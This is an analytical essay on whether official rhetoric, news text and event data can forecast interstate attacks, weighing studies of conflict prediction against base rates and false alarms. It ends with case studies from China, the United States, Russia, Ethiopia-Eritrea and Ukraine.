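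Mueller and Rauh looked for something that changes within a country over time. They collected more than 700,000 articles on 185 countries that the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Economist* had published since 1975. A topic model, which is software that finds groups of words that tend to appear together, sorted the text into subjects such as court proceedings or the economy. Nobody had to choose the words in advance. Each country's news in a given year then became a short list of percentages, one for each topic, which they used in a regression:

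risk of conflict next year = a + bᵢ + c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + …

Here s₁ and s₂ are the shares of this year's news on each topic, and c₁ and c₂ measure how strongly each topic is associated with later conflict. The constant bᵢ represents country i's usual level of risk. To forecast timing, Mueller and Rauh estimated the whole equation but left bᵢ out of the forecast.

An invented example shows why they left the constants out. Suppose the usual risk is 10 percent in one country and 1 percent in another, and changes in the news move either figure by up to 3 points. With the constants included, the violent country always scores at least 7 percent and the peaceful one at most 4 percent, so the peaceful country would never rank first, however alarming its news. Without the constants, an unusually bad year in the peaceful country stands out.

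Mueller and Rauh tested the method forward in time, with a separate forecast for each year from 1996 to 2014. *Can machine learning help policymakers detect conflict?*, from the Barcelona School of Economics, reports that the method caught about 80 percent of civil war onsets. That figure does not account for false alarms, so a forecaster who warned about every country every year would score 100 percent.

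Much of the forecasting power came from topics that received less coverage before a conflict, such as judicial procedures. A drop in court reporting is not a pretext for war, so the success of a news model is not evidence that pretexts give warning.

*The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) used more than 4 million news articles to make monthly forecasts of conflict outbreaks, defined as any deaths from fighting after a period without them. The monthly chance of an outbreak was close to 40 percent just after a conflict had stopped, 0.5 percent after two years, and about 0.2 percent after ten. Almost 90 percent of outbreaks came within two years of the previous violence, so a model can score well by predicting that recent violence will return. News text was most useful for countries that had been peaceful for a long time, where past violence could not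 inform the forecasts.

These results mainly concern civil wars and other internal violence. The point about timing still applies to pairs of states, because a structural baseline, such as a long-standing territorial claim, can identify which two states might go to war but not the month in which war would start.

### Adding claims to the baseline

Gleditsch and Ward (2013), in *Forecasting is Difficult, Especially about the Future*, argued that models of conflict between states forecast poorly because most leave out what the states are quarrelling about. Geography and power affect whether two states can fight, but not whether they have a reason to. Gleditsch and Ward used the Issue Correlates of War (ICOW) project's records of contested issues and of attempts to manage them, which improved forecasts on data not used to fit the model.

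This is encouraging for anyone who studies official statements, because ICOW records a territorial claim only when a government makes one, and a list of such claims seems to add something to a structural baseline. But the result concerns whether a claim exists and how governments handle it, and it doesn't show that the wording of a speech adds anything more. The ICOW researchers also compiled the list long after most of the events. Since ICOW's territorial data end in 2001, a forecaster would have to update them before using the model on current disputes.

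### Adding events to the baseline

Event data change every month, so they should help predict when a war will start. They have worked well for forecasting conflict within countries. *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2013) made monthly forecasts six months ahead and reported few false alarms and few missed cases. Mueller and Rauh were struck by how accurately the model predicted whether a country would be in a civil war.

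Herlé tested whether event data also help predict disputes between states. The baseline had 11 features, including rivalry, years since the last dispute, a shared border, distance, alliances, nuclear weapons and major-power status. Herlé then added 268 counts, each of how often one type of event had happened between the two states in the previous month.

The models were almost perfect at identifying whether a dispute was under way in a given month. The baseline had an AUC of 0.992, and adding events lowered it slightly to 0.986. Leakage likely explains much of this high performance, and it probably also inflated the scores in *Words of War*. Disputes lasted about six months on average, and Herlé divided the months between training and test sets without regard to date, so a model tested on one month of a dispute had nearly always trained on other months of it.

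Predicting the month a dispute began was much harder. The table shows how a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, scored with and without the event counts.

| Score for new disputes | Baseline only | Baseline and events |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.678 | 0.748 |
| Average precision | 0.233 | 0.241 |
| F2 | 0.254 | 0.114 |

Average precision summarises a model's precision across all warning thresholds. F2 combines precision and recall but gives more weight to recall. Herlé calculated F2 at a single threshold, counting a case as a warning only if the model gave it a probability above 50 percent.

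Herlé concluded that the event counts did not help and slightly worsened the forecasts. The F2 score supports this, but the scores that don't depend on a single threshold rose. Adding the event counts seems to have improved the ranking of cases while leaving fewer of them above the 50 percent threshold. A lower threshold might have led to a different conclusion.

The better ranking may still not provide early warning. In nearly half of the months that Herlé counted as having no new dispute, an old dispute was still going on. The model could use newspaper reports of fighting from the previous month to distinguish these continuing disputes from new ones. That would raise the AUC without helping anyone distinguish the period just before a dispute from ordinary peace.

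A different type of model did best with the full data, with an AUC of 0.784. It found only about a tenth of the new disputes, and about half of its warnings were correct. Even that precision depends on Herlé having discarded most of the peaceful months, which left about 11 other months for each new dispute. The real ratio is about 5,010 to 1. At that ratio, the same error rates would produce roughly 470 false alarms for every correct warning, or fewer if most of the false alarms came from disputes already under way. Herlé considers the models for new disputes unfit for early warning.

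Acts of violence, such as fighting with small arms, contributed most to identifying current disputes. Threats and demands, the events closest to justification rhetoric, were not among the top three. The model also treats each pair of states as a unit, so it can't show which state is the aggressor.

### Measuring threat and hostility

Two other projects measure how states or their elites see other countries, which is closer to measuring rhetoric than counting events is. *The Geopolitical Threat Index* (Trubowitz and Watanabe 2021) uses *New York Times* news summaries to estimate how threatening American elites considered other countries between 1861 and 2017. The index matches the periods historians regard as dangerous for the United States and identifies the countries that posed a threat at the time.

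This is a sensible way to check a measure of threat, but an index that rose only after an attack could also pass this check. Trubowitz and Watanabe compare their index with older measures based on military strength and state behaviour, but that comparison doesn't show whether the index would improve a forecast that already used those measures. A high score is also hard to interpret as a warning. Threat inflation, such as that before the Iraq War, could raise the score whether or not the danger was real, and a high score could precede an attack by the United States or one against it.

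Gannon (2025), in *Fighting Words*, used governments' own documents. The study covers 449 national security strategies and defence white papers from 92 countries, published between 1962 and 2024. For each country that a document mentions, Gannon calculated

affective salience = salience × affinity

Salience runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how early and how often the document mentions the country. Affinity runs from −1 for hostile language to 1 for friendly language, and Gannon used language models to help estimate it. Russia was the most prominent country in Ukraine's 2017 document and the language about it was hostile, which gave a score of −0.77.

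Gannon then tested whether the score was related to crises that began the following year with the two states on opposite sides, and found that more hostile language was associated with more crises. The results table labels its figures as log odds, but their positive signs would then mean that friendly language comes before crises, the opposite of what Gannon concludes. The figures make sense as odds ratios, which also fit the reported significance levels. On that reading, language as hostile as Ukraine's about Russia multiplies the odds of a crisis by about 60 compared with neutral language.

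Controlling for differences in military power, distance and regime type barely changes this result. But Gannon did not control for rivalry or past disputes, and his comparisons show that governments write more negatively about their rivals. The score may therefore mostly identify pairs of states already known to be hostile.

A stricter version of the test compares each pair of states only with itself in other years. The odds then rise by a factor of about 2.3 instead of 60, and the statistical evidence is weak (p < 0.1). Only 212 observations remain, down from 14,508 in the simplest version. The documents seem good at showing which states are enemies but much less informative about when a crisis will come, the same difficulty Mueller and Rauh found with other predictors.

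Gannon also fitted the crisis model to all the available cases without testing it on new ones. This matters because a statistically significant variable may be of little use for prediction. Herlé describes a 2010 study that removed the two most important predictors from each of two famous civil war models. The models still had many significant variables, but they predicted no better than a model with only one variable.

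Security documents can also be out of date when a crisis comes, because many governments publish them only once every few years. In 2013, the year before Russia seized Crimea, Ukraine's defence ministry still wrote of developing a strategic partnership with Russia.

### Systems running in 2026

*Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* (Mueller, Rauh and Seimon, 2024) describes conflictforecast.org, the most developed public forecasting system that uses news text. The system covers more than 170 countries and uses past violence and 15 news topics to issue monthly forecasts for the next 3 and 12 months. Most of the articles come from the BBC's monitoring service, which translates and summarises foreign media, including state-controlled outlets. The model's input therefore includes some official rhetoric, mixed with all the other news coverage.

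The system responds slowly to sudden changes in the news because Mueller and colleagues smooth the topic figures, reducing the weight of old articles by a fifth each month. If the volume of news is steady, the latest month makes up a fifth of the total, so a burst of hostile statements shortly before an attack would have a limited effect. They provide a second version that ignores past violence and reacts more strongly to the news. They also state that they "do not predict external wars like invasions of one country by another".

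ViEWS, a forecasting project that set the standard for work on political violence in Africa, doesn't fill this gap either. Herlé notes that it groups wars between states with civil wars because its source data do not separate them.

*The AI-GPR Index* (Iacoviello and Tong, 2026) introduced a newer Federal Reserve index in March 2026. A language model scored about 5 million articles from three American newspapers to produce a daily measure of geopolitical risk from 1960 to 2025. The index measures how much risk the newspapers reported on a given day, not the probability that one state will attack another.

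None of these systems forecasts an attack by one named state on another. Prediction markets put odds on particular invasions, but those odds come from traders' judgment, not from a model of news or speeches. Helbing and colleagues point out that such markets have a short history, which makes it hard to know how well they forecast rare wars.

The lack of a system for forecasting interstate attacks is partly a problem of data. Mueller and colleagues can update their model every month because the Uppsala Conflict Data Program releases its death counts within about a month. The Correlates of War Project's records of disputes between states stop in 2014. A forecaster could use the Uppsala counts instead, but they leave out most threats and any seizure of land that killed nobody, and they cover very few attacks between states on which to train a model.

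## False alarms and wars that came without warning words

None of these systems offers a detector that reads official statements and flags pairs of states in which one seems to be making a case for attacking the other. Suppose researchers built one and used it to watch 2,000 pairs for a year, and attacks occurred in 10 of them. If the detector caught 90 percent of the attacks, it would correctly flag 9 pairs. If it also wrongly flagged 10 percent of the 1,990 quiet pairs, it would raise 199 false alarms. Only 9 of the 208 flagged pairs would then involve an attack, or about 4 percent.

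Catching all ten attacks would barely raise the share of alarms that come true, because the 199 false alarms would remain. For that share to reach half, the false alarms would have to fall to 9, or about 1 in every 220 quiet pairs. Hunt reported no false alarms among his peaceful pairs, but he would need more than 600 such pairs to establish a rate that low.

Checking more often also produces more false alarms. If the detector wrongly flagged a random 10 percent of quiet pairs every month instead of every year, 72 percent of quiet pairs would have at least one false alarm within a year.

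An analyst can do much better with a second kind of evidence. Suppose satellite pictures show troops massing at the border, which is 20 times as likely before an attack as in a quiet year. The flag has already brought the odds of an attack to 9 to 199. Multiplying by 20 gives 180 to 199, or a chance of about 47 percent.

This calculation assumes that the two signs are independent, so that in quiet years troops move no more often when speeches are angry than when they are calm. But one insult can lead a government to make a threat and hold an exercise in the same week. Suppose troops mass before 80 percent of attacks and in 4 percent of quiet pairs, which gives the ratio of 20. If they mass in 16 percent of the quiet pairs with angry speeches, the ratio for a pair that the detector has already flagged is only 5, and the chance of an attack is about 18 percent.

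Even a 4 percent chance of attack can justify cheap precautions, such as buying more satellite pictures. It would rarely justify evacuating a border province, because the government would order about 23 evacuations for every attack.

### Propaganda for war and propaganda for calm

Some false alarms are worse than random error, because a government may use its harshest language when it wants to avoid a fight. The political scientist Frances Yaping Wang (2018) explains this in *The Dog that Barks*, arguing that an autocratic government runs a propaganda campaign on a foreign dispute when it and its public want different things.

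If the public wants a softer policy than the government's, the government runs a mobilization campaign to win support for something risky. If the public wants a harder policy, the government runs a pacification campaign, which sounds tough but prepares people for a moderate outcome. If the public and the government already agree, on either a hard or a soft policy, the government doesn't need a campaign.

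According to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Professor Frances Wang Addresses Art of State Manipulation in New Book*, Wang told an audience that a campaign involves a deliberate rise in coverage over a short time. A pacification campaign begins with state media winning trust by echoing the public's anger and sounding tough, because nationalists tend to see moderation as weakness. Officials then let people vent on social media, hoping they will calm down and accept a milder policy.

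Wang tested the theory on 19 Chinese territorial crises, using the content of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, and traced four of the crises in detail. She reports strong support for the theory. She later extended the test to 21 crises and reached a similar conclusion.

The theory uses what the public and the government want to predict whether there will be a campaign. A forecaster has to reason backwards, inferring the government's intention from the campaign and the public's mood. In principle, a campaign would point to a hard policy if the public was reluctant and to a moderate one if it was furious. But the public's mood is hard to measure in a country that censors its press and social media. Someone studying a crisis years later also knows how it ended, which can easily bias their judgment of what the government intended at the start.

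Wang's clearest case of mobilization is China's 1979 war with Vietnam. *Frances Yaping Wang's "The Art of State Persuasion"* (Wang 2024), a short note on her book, describes the propaganda around that war as among the most extensive in Chinese history and says it lasted a decade. China invaded on 17 February 1979, so most of that decade must have come after the attack. The size of the whole campaign would therefore mainly reflect how China kept up support for a conflict that had already started.

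Her best-known case of pacification is the 2016 South China Sea arbitration. On 12 July a tribunal in The Hague ruled for the Philippines and rejected China's claim to historic rights over most of the sea. Chinese state media attacked the tribunal furiously, but when protesters gathered outside KFC restaurants, newspapers told them this was not the way to show patriotism. In October China and the Philippines began talks.

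In the preliminary draft *Don't Say I Have Not Warned You*, the political scientist Jackie Wong (2022) treats China's rhetoric in the same dispute as a true warning of escalation, whereas Wang treats it as a sign of moderation. He bases this on a sequence in which China described the Philippine position as an "invasion" and then held costly military drills, which he dates to 12 July, before negotiations followed on 19 October.

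Both readings fit the record, because Wong counts the drills as the outcome and Wang looks at the policy that followed. Wang's reading gives the right answer to whether China would attack the Philippines. But the case supports her theory less than it seems to. China had begun a week of drills on 5 July, before the ruling, and the new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, wanted better relations with Beijing. The talks might have happened regardless of what the newspapers printed.

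### Telling the motives apart in advance

Governments also run propaganda campaigns for reasons other than preparing the public for war or calming it. *Authoritarian Propaganda Campaigns on Foreign Affairs* (Chubb and Wang, 2023) distinguishes four motives: to mobilize the public, to signal to foreign governments, to divert attention from trouble at home, and to pacify the public. Each motive suggests signs an analyst could look for before the outcome is known. The signs in the table are inferred from these motives, and readers who don't know how each crisis ended still need to test them.

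| Motive | Marks to look for in the texts and their timing |
|---|---|
| Mobilize | Requests for sacrifice, reasons why the cost of force is worth paying, claims that peaceful means have failed |
| Signal | A named foreign government, a demand it could meet, publication in foreign languages and by senior officials |
| Divert | A rise in coverage that follows a scandal or slump at home and no new foreign event |
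| Pacify | Praise for how the government is handling the dispute, claims that it has already won, appeals to stay calm |

Some of these signs overlap. A government that praises its own handling of a dispute may be calming its people or building the trust it needs to send them to war. One campaign can also serve several motives, and their balance may change during a crisis. Appeals to stay calm seem the most useful sign, because a government that wants its citizens ready for war has less reason to restrain them. But such a government may still discourage street protests for reasons unrelated to its foreign policy.

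Wang (2025), in *The Art of Persuasion*, suggests that policymakers can tell the two kinds of campaign apart by their mechanics. Some analysts already work from fixed questions of this sort. In March 2026 the defence intelligence company Janes asked whether China was preparing its people for an invasion of Taiwan in the next six to twelve months. In its report, *China very likely to balance coercive rhetoric against Taiwan with positive messaging* (Janes, 2026), the company looked for calls to remove the Taiwanese government, calls to protect "Chinese" citizens on the island, and language that dehumanises the Taiwanese.

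Questions like these are better than a general impression of hostility because anyone can check later whether Janes answered them correctly. The title also forecasts that in 2026 China would mix threats with friendly messages to manage escalation. But answering "no" to all three questions would not rule out a surprise, and the longest period they cover ends in March 2027.

### Why leaders bluff

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (James Fearon, 1995) gives a more general reason to distrust threats, one that does not depend on censorship or propaganda. War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so both would usually prefer some settlement to fighting. Suppose two states dispute a province, the challenger would win a war 60 percent of the time, and each side's losses from fighting would equal a tenth of the province's value. The challenger would then prefer any share above 50 percent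 to war, and the other side would prefer any settlement that leaves the challenger less than 70 percent.

They may still miss the settlement, because each government knows more than its opponent about its own strength and willingness to fight, and each gains by exaggerating. If the challenger can convince its opponent that war would do the challenger no harm, it can hold out for 60 percent instead of 50. A speech is an easy way to try, so governments that would fight and governments that wouldn't have the same reason to give one, and an opponent who knows this should learn nothing from it.

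Threats are better evidence of coming war when governments have a strong reason not to bluff. Suppose 1 in 10 governments with a grievance would fight, and all of those make threats. If all the others bluff, a government that makes a threat still has a 10 percent chance of fighting. If fear of humiliation stops four-fifths of the others from bluffing, that chance rises to about 36 percent.

The main candidate for such a cost is the anger of a leader's own public when he threatens and then backs down, which political scientists call an audience cost. Scholars have disputed whether audience costs exist in autocracies. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) tested this with two survey experiments in China. Respondents disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened to use force, but they approved of vague threats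 even when no action followed.

The experiments imply that an analyst should give more weight to a threat that names an action than to a warning of "serious consequences", but governments seldom make such specific threats. The survey evidence is also limited, because respondents were predicting their reactions to a scenario, and a government that controls the news can change what its people hear about a retreat.

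Even without a speech, a government can make it harder for itself to back down. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, pointed out that protests in autocracies are risky for the government and hard to suppress, so its choice to allow or stop marches against a foreign country is informative. Wong's list of Chinese disputes includes nationalist protests in 1999, 2005, 2010 and 2012. China did not go to war with the United States or Japan after any of them.

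This doesn't refute Weiss, because protests may show only that a government won't back down, not that it will attack. A state that would fight only if invaded is still sincere when it threatens to fight. Costly signals can distinguish determined governments from weak ones, but a forecaster of aggression also needs to know which governments intend to attack.

### What Chinese threats have foreshadowed

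Wong argues that China's official rhetoric is informative because China uses it to win support and reduce resistance before escalating. For the 2022 draft, he collected 10,658 *People's Daily* articles on 22 crises and disputes between 1949 and 2020. He used a dictionary of more than 170 phrases to measure how far each article presented the dispute as a threat to China's core interests or survival. This language was stronger in the 30 days and the 10 days before China escalated than before it de-escalated.

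That comparison is easier than a forecaster's task. For the Korean War, it sets the weeks before China attacked in October 1950 against those before the armistice of July 1953. Any reader would expect angrier newspapers in the first period. The draft includes no months in which China neither escalated nor made peace, so it cannot show how often the same language appears without either one following. The escalations it covers also range from military attacks to trade sanctions and street protests.

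*Of Words and Deeds*, Wong's later book project, separates these outcomes. Across 26 disputes and crises, he finds that only military actions reliably followed from a case made in advance, while economic and diplomatic sanctions did not. He argues that a military move may bring in other countries, so China has to persuade them to stay out, whereas an import ban is unlikely to draw in foreign troops. In the model by Che and colleagues, an aggressor has the same concern about a victim's neighbours.

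A stricter test came in Wong (2026), *Forecasting the use of force*, which covers every day from 2016 to 2022. Wong took 1,111 *People's Daily* articles with Taiwan in the title and counted 19 phrases that implied bad consequences without naming an action or a date. The score for each article was

threat score = (threat phrases / all words) × 100

He compared the daily average with the next day's entries in an events database. He counted only events classed as fighting and the use of force, excluding verbal threats to avoid predicting threats from threats. A one-point rise in the score was associated with 2.7 times higher odds of escalation the next day.

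One point is a very large change, since it means that one word in every hundred belongs to a threat phrase. The highest score for any article was 2.06. An article of 1,000 words with one such phrase scores 0.1, which would multiply the odds by only about 1.1. The newspaper had no article about Taiwan on more than half of the days, and Wong counted those days as having no threat.

The lead time is also short. Wong's main figure is for the day before an event, and averages over three or five days gave similar results. A forecaster may be able to predict such events without any text, since a foreign visit to Taipei can provoke both an editorial and a military exercise. Wong did not compare the forecasts with a baseline that included the visits.

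The study is good evidence that Chinese threats go with military pressure, but China did not attack Taiwan in those seven years, so the study contains no case of the event most people want to predict. None of what the database recorded as a use of force was an invasion, a blockade that starved the island, or a battle.

The choice of newspaper matters too. Wong, Chan and Foster, in *Tying-Hands Versus Bluster*, examined threats in 3,635 articles from the same years. Military threats in the *People's Daily* predicted flights by Chinese aircraft into Taiwan's air defence zone, but threats in less authoritative outlets such as the *Global Times* did not. The government can disown a lesser newspaper, so it risks little by bluffing there. These louder outlets attract foreign attention, but an analyst who counted every hostile article equally would make the useful threats harder to detect.

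It also partly reconciles Wong with Wang. Heavy, angry coverage can calm the public while a few carefully worded threats in the leading newspaper precede a show of force. Neither finding shows which words would come before an invasion.

Godwin and Miller (2013), in *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, suggest that China has often used a series of warnings first to deter an opponent, and then to justify force if deterrence failed. When the warnings work, China doesn't use force, and a researcher counts them as false alarms. Some threats that look like bluffs in the data may have been serious.

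### Attacks without warning words

The detector in the invented example missed only one attack in ten, but it would miss at least half if half of all attacks came without any justification rhetoric beforehand. If it caught all the others and still wrongly flagged 10 percent of quiet pairs, a clean result would lower the chance of an attack only from 0.5 percent to about 0.3 percent.

According to Wang's theory, a government that agrees with a hawkish public doesn't need a campaign, which helps to explain why some wars begin without one. Argentina had claimed the Falkland Islands since 1833, and most Argentines already believed the islands were theirs. On 1 March 1982 Argentina's foreign ministry warned that it might end talks with Britain and choose whatever procedure suited it best. Argentine forces landed on 2 April, and crowds celebrated in Buenos Aires. The old claim showed that the islands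 were at risk, but the only new warning was the ministry's one vague sentence a month earlier.

In other cases leaders used friendly talk to conceal an operation. In February 1999 India's prime minister travelled to Lahore and signed a declaration with Pakistan's prime minister on reducing the risk of conflict. Pakistani troops were meanwhile taking up positions near the town of Kargil, on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. India found them in May, and Pakistan's government said they were Kashmiri militants. The fighting killed roughly a thousand people. Again the dispute was well known, but anyone judging the risk of war by the two governments' latest statements would have lowered their estimate of it.

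A fait accompli, in which a state takes something before anyone can respond, also lets leaders postpone the justification. On 27 February 2014, armed men without insignia seized the parliament building in Crimea. Russia's upper house authorised the use of force in Ukraine two days later, citing danger to Russian citizens. On 4 March President Putin said the armed men were local self-defence groups and that Russia was not considering annexation. He signed the annexation treaty on 18 March, and in April he acknowledged that Russian soldiers had been in Crimea. Russia had complained about the treatment of Russian speakers for years, but the specific case for taking Crimea came largely after the seizure began.

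Some attackers offer no justification at the time. Israel destroyed an unfinished Iraqi reactor on 7 June 1981 and called the raid self-defence the next day. But when it bombed a suspected reactor in Syria on 6 September 2007, it said nothing, partly to let Syria avoid retaliating, and it did not acknowledge the attack until March 2018. Democracies can keep an air raid secret as well as dictatorships can, because a raid needs few soldiers and no public consent. Warning words are therefore more likely before a long ground war than before a single strike.

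False alarms can also lead analysts to miss a real attack. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, declared 1971 the "year of decision" in the conflict with Israel, but the year passed without a war. In the spring of 1973 he again spoke of preparing for battle and Egyptian forces held manoeuvres. Israel mobilised at considerable expense, but no attack came. When Egypt moved troops towards the Suez Canal that autumn under cover of another exercise, Israeli intelligence put the chance of war very low until almost the last day. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

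Israel's analysts heard Sadat's threats, which expressed a real wish to recover the Sinai by force. But each time a threat went unfulfilled, the analysts gave less weight to the next. That was sensible as long as nothing else had changed, but new equipment and Egyptian plans had made an attack more practical.

### American threats in 2025 and 2026

President Trump publicly threatened several countries in 2025, and force followed in some cases but not in others, so the United States offers a test of whether threats predict force. The table includes cases in which an American leader threatened military action against a named country or its territory, or refused to rule it out. The right-hand column shows what happened in the following twelve months.

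| Place and date of statement | Main reason given | Use of American force within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland, 7 January 2025 | American security | None |
| Panama Canal, 7 January 2025 | Fees and Chinese influence | None |
| Iran, 30 March 2025 | Nuclear programme | Bombing of nuclear sites, 22 June 2025 |
| Venezuela, 15 October 2025 | Drug trafficking | Air strikes and capture of President Maduro, 3 January 2026 |
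| Nigeria, 1 November 2025 | Killing of Christians | Air strikes on militants, 25 December 2025, with Nigeria's consent |

Force followed three of the five threats, but Nigeria approved the strikes on its territory, so only two of the five were followed by an attack on another state against its government's will. That is a precision of 40 percent, ten times that of the imaginary detector.

But this list covers only threats that made headlines, and a complete one would include more empty threats. The day after Maduro's capture, Trump said that a military operation in Colombia sounded good to him, and three days later he invited its president to the White House. The starting odds are also much higher than 1 in 200 when a country has forces around the world and its president has just mentioned bombing.

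Greenland shows that a long campaign of justification may reveal little about whether a state will use force. Trump said repeatedly that the United States needed the island for its security, told Congress in March 2025 that it would get it "one way or the other", and in January 2026 threatened new tariffs on European countries that opposed him. On 21 January he ruled out force and, after talks with NATO's secretary general, dropped the tariff threat. A detector trained to find security claims, territorial demands and refusals to rule out war would have flagged Greenland for the whole year. Trump may have been bluffing to get a better bargain, as Fearon's argument would suggest, or he may have been sincere and changed his mind when resistance grew.

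The last public statements before the American attacks on Iran were misleading. On 19 June 2025 the White House announced that Trump would decide within two weeks whether to join Israel's attack on Iran. American bombers struck three days later. Trump threatened Iran again on 2 January 2026, this time over its violence against protesters. On 28 February the United States and Israel began a much larger air campaign, which Trump justified chiefly by the danger from Iran's missiles and nuclear programme. This change shows the risk of tracking only one justification. An analyst who followed statements about protesters would have found fewer and fewer of them as the attack approached.

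Trump also played down the chance of a war with Venezuela in an interview in early November, two months before the raid on Caracas. His government had said for months that it was fighting drug traffickers, and since September American forces had been sinking boats that it accused of carrying drugs. In early December Trump pardoned a former president of Honduras whom an American court had convicted of drug trafficking. Later that month he also demanded that Venezuela return oil, land and other assets that he said it had stolen.

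The pardon and the demand for oil are reasons to doubt that drugs were the whole motive, and after the raid Trump spoke openly about American companies taking over oil production. Yet the drug accusations were among the best public signs that the raid was coming, and as in Hanoi's case in the 1960s, a forecaster could learn from the government's account without believing it.

Military movements distinguished these cases better than speeches did. The United States sent long-range bombers to the Indian Ocean in March 2025 and an aircraft carrier to the Caribbean that November. No invasion force gathered off Greenland, where the troops who arrived in January 2026 were small groups of Danish and other European soldiers. This supports considering military movements alongside speeches when judging the risk of war, though it is easy to choose the right movements once the outcome is known. The United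 States also sends carriers to many places it doesn't attack.

### Russia, the Baltic states and Belarus

Russian officials have complained since the 1990s about the treatment of Russian speakers in Estonia and Latvia. These complaints have changed little in thirty years, so they have been a poor guide to the timing of any attack. In April 2025 Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, made a more specific threat on a visit to Belarus, saying that Poland and the Baltic states would suffer first if NATO attacked Russia or Belarus.

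His statement was conditional and presented any Russian attack as defence of an ally. Both an aggressor and a government that only wanted to deter aggression could use that wording. Russia's treaty with Belarus promised help against an attack, and the two armies held a large exercise, Zapad-2025, that September. A detector combining rhetoric with troop movements might well have flagged Russia's relations with Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania.

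No invasion followed in the next twelve months, so these would have been four false alarms. But the same statement can count as a success if the forecaster was asked to predict any militarized dispute rather than an invasion. About twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace on the night of 9 September 2025. Ten days later Estonia reported that three Russian fighters had spent twelve minutes in its airspace, which Russia denied.

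The lack of a Russian attack on the Baltic states or Poland is also weak evidence for any general conclusion, because Russia's army was busy with its full-scale war in Ukraine and these countries belong to NATO. The same words might mean something else when neither is true.

### Ethiopia and Eritrea

The dispute between Ethiopia and Eritrea was still unresolved in late November 2026. Ethiopia lost its coast when Eritrea became independent in 1993, and in October 2023 Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed began a public campaign for access to the Red Sea. The campaign first led to a quarrel with Somalia over a port deal that Ethiopia made with the breakaway region of Somaliland in January 2024. Turkey brokered a compromise that December, and Ethiopia and Somalia did not fight.

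Attention then turned to Eritrea and its port of Assab. By November 2026, Ethiopia and Eritrea had no diplomatic ties, according to *Will Ethiopia and Eritrea Go to War?* (The Rio Times, 2026). On 2 November, Eritrea's government published a list of statements by Ethiopian officials, *Ethiopia's Overtly Declared War Agenda Against Eritrea* (Eritrea Ministry of Information, 2026). According to the list, Abiy demanded sovereign access to the sea, by negotiation if possible and by force if necessary.

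If the quotation is accurate, it is close to an explicit threat. But Eritrea chose which statements to include and has an interest in making Ethiopia look like an aggressor. A fair reader would check each statement against a recording, note its date and look for conciliatory statements from the same officials. The list is itself justification rhetoric if Eritrea uses it to support its own military action.

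Fighting had reached the border by the middle of the month. allAfrica's *Ethiopia-Eritrea Fighting Reignites, Raising Fears of Wider War* (2026) describes Ethiopian forces pushing fighters from Ethiopia's Tigray region towards Eritrea, and mentions reports of skirmishes and artillery fire near Badme. A dispute over this town started a war between the two countries in 1998. A boundary commission awarded it to Eritrea in 2002, but Ethiopia held it for years afterwards.

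On 26 November, Abiy told parliament that Ethiopia did not intend to invade Eritrea to gain access to the sea. allAfrica's *'Stop Arming Ethiopia's Enemies'* (2026) adds that he wanted to obtain access through dialogue. In the same speech, he accused Eritrea of arming Ethiopia's enemies. Africa Confidential's *Abiy draws a line at Assab as Badme flares* (2026) reports that he warned of consequences if it continued.

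The speech could be read as the start of a retreat from the demand for Assab, but it also replaced an unlawful reason for war, the wish for a port, with one that sounds like self-defence. The promise not to invade can't settle the question, because Lebow's steps include such denials. Eritrea's reply the same day, *Ethiopia's Calculated Use of Maritime Diplomacy to Camouflage its Irredentist Ambitions* (Eritrea Ministry of Information, 2026), urged other governments to judge Ethiopia by its officials' explicit statements and actions rather than its diplomatic language.

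The actions were ambiguous too. Ethiopian troops were near Badme at least partly because they were fighting the Tigrayans, so their presence was much weaker evidence of a planned invasion than it would have been in peacetime. A build-up on the road to Assab, far to the southeast of Badme and of the fighting in Tigray, would be harder to explain that way. The case for a pretext would also be stronger if Eritrea stopped supplying the armed groups, or offered use of the port while keeping sovereignty over it, and Ethiopia then turned to a new grievance.

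## Ukraine in 2021 and 2022: the rhetoric, the staged pretexts and their exposure

The crisis over Ukraine has a known outcome, unlike the quarrel between Ethiopia and Eritrea. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. Its officials had for years accused Ukraine's government of mistreating Russian speakers, and for months had also accused it of threatening Russia. Putin's speeches are online, commercial satellites photographed his army, and American officials published some of their intelligence. Few wars have such a full public record of the months before them, so this one is a good test of what an analyst could have learned from official rhetoric before the invasion.

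### From partnership to accusations of genocide

In September 2005 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, still spoke of a shared wish to improve relations with Ukraine. Researchers writing in The Conversation trace the change in rhetoric to 2008, the year NATO promised that Ukraine would one day become a member. On 25 June that year Russia's foreign ministry said it was "astounded" by the Ukrainian government's sympathy for Nazi collaborators, and on 11 September it accused Ukraine of driving the Russian language out of public life. In these statements the ministry complained of wrongs but did not call for force, so they were not yet justification rhetoric.

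Talk of partnership largely returned between 2010 and 2013, when the pro-Russian Viktor Yanukovych was Ukraine's president. In February 2014 he fled after months of protests in which his government killed demonstrators. Russia's UN ambassador called the protesters "fascist-inspired radicals", and Putin called the change of government a coup.

Putin then justified taking Crimea by arguing that Russian speakers there were in danger, that the peninsula was historically Russian, that its people had chosen Russia in a referendum, and that NATO's navy might otherwise end up in Sevastopol. Together they formed an irredentist claim. Russian troops already controlled Crimea when he made most of these arguments.

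War followed between Ukraine and Russian-backed separatists in the eastern region of Donbas, and Russia accused Ukraine of killing civilians there. In July 2021 Putin published a long essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people and that Ukraine could be truly sovereign only in partnership with Russia. The essay went back to the ninth century and demanded no specific territory, but it ended with a veiled threat that those who used Russia's historical lands against it would destroy their own country.

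The table sorts the main statements by the kind of claim they made.

| Date | Russian claim or demand | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| June–September 2008 | Ukraine honours Nazi collaborators and suppresses Russian | Complaint about history and kin, without a call for force |
| March 2014 | Crimea is Russian and its people need protection | Irredentist claim |
| From 2014 | Ukraine is killing civilians in Donbas | Protection of kin |
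| July 2021 | Ukrainians and Russians are one people | Historical claim with a veiled threat |
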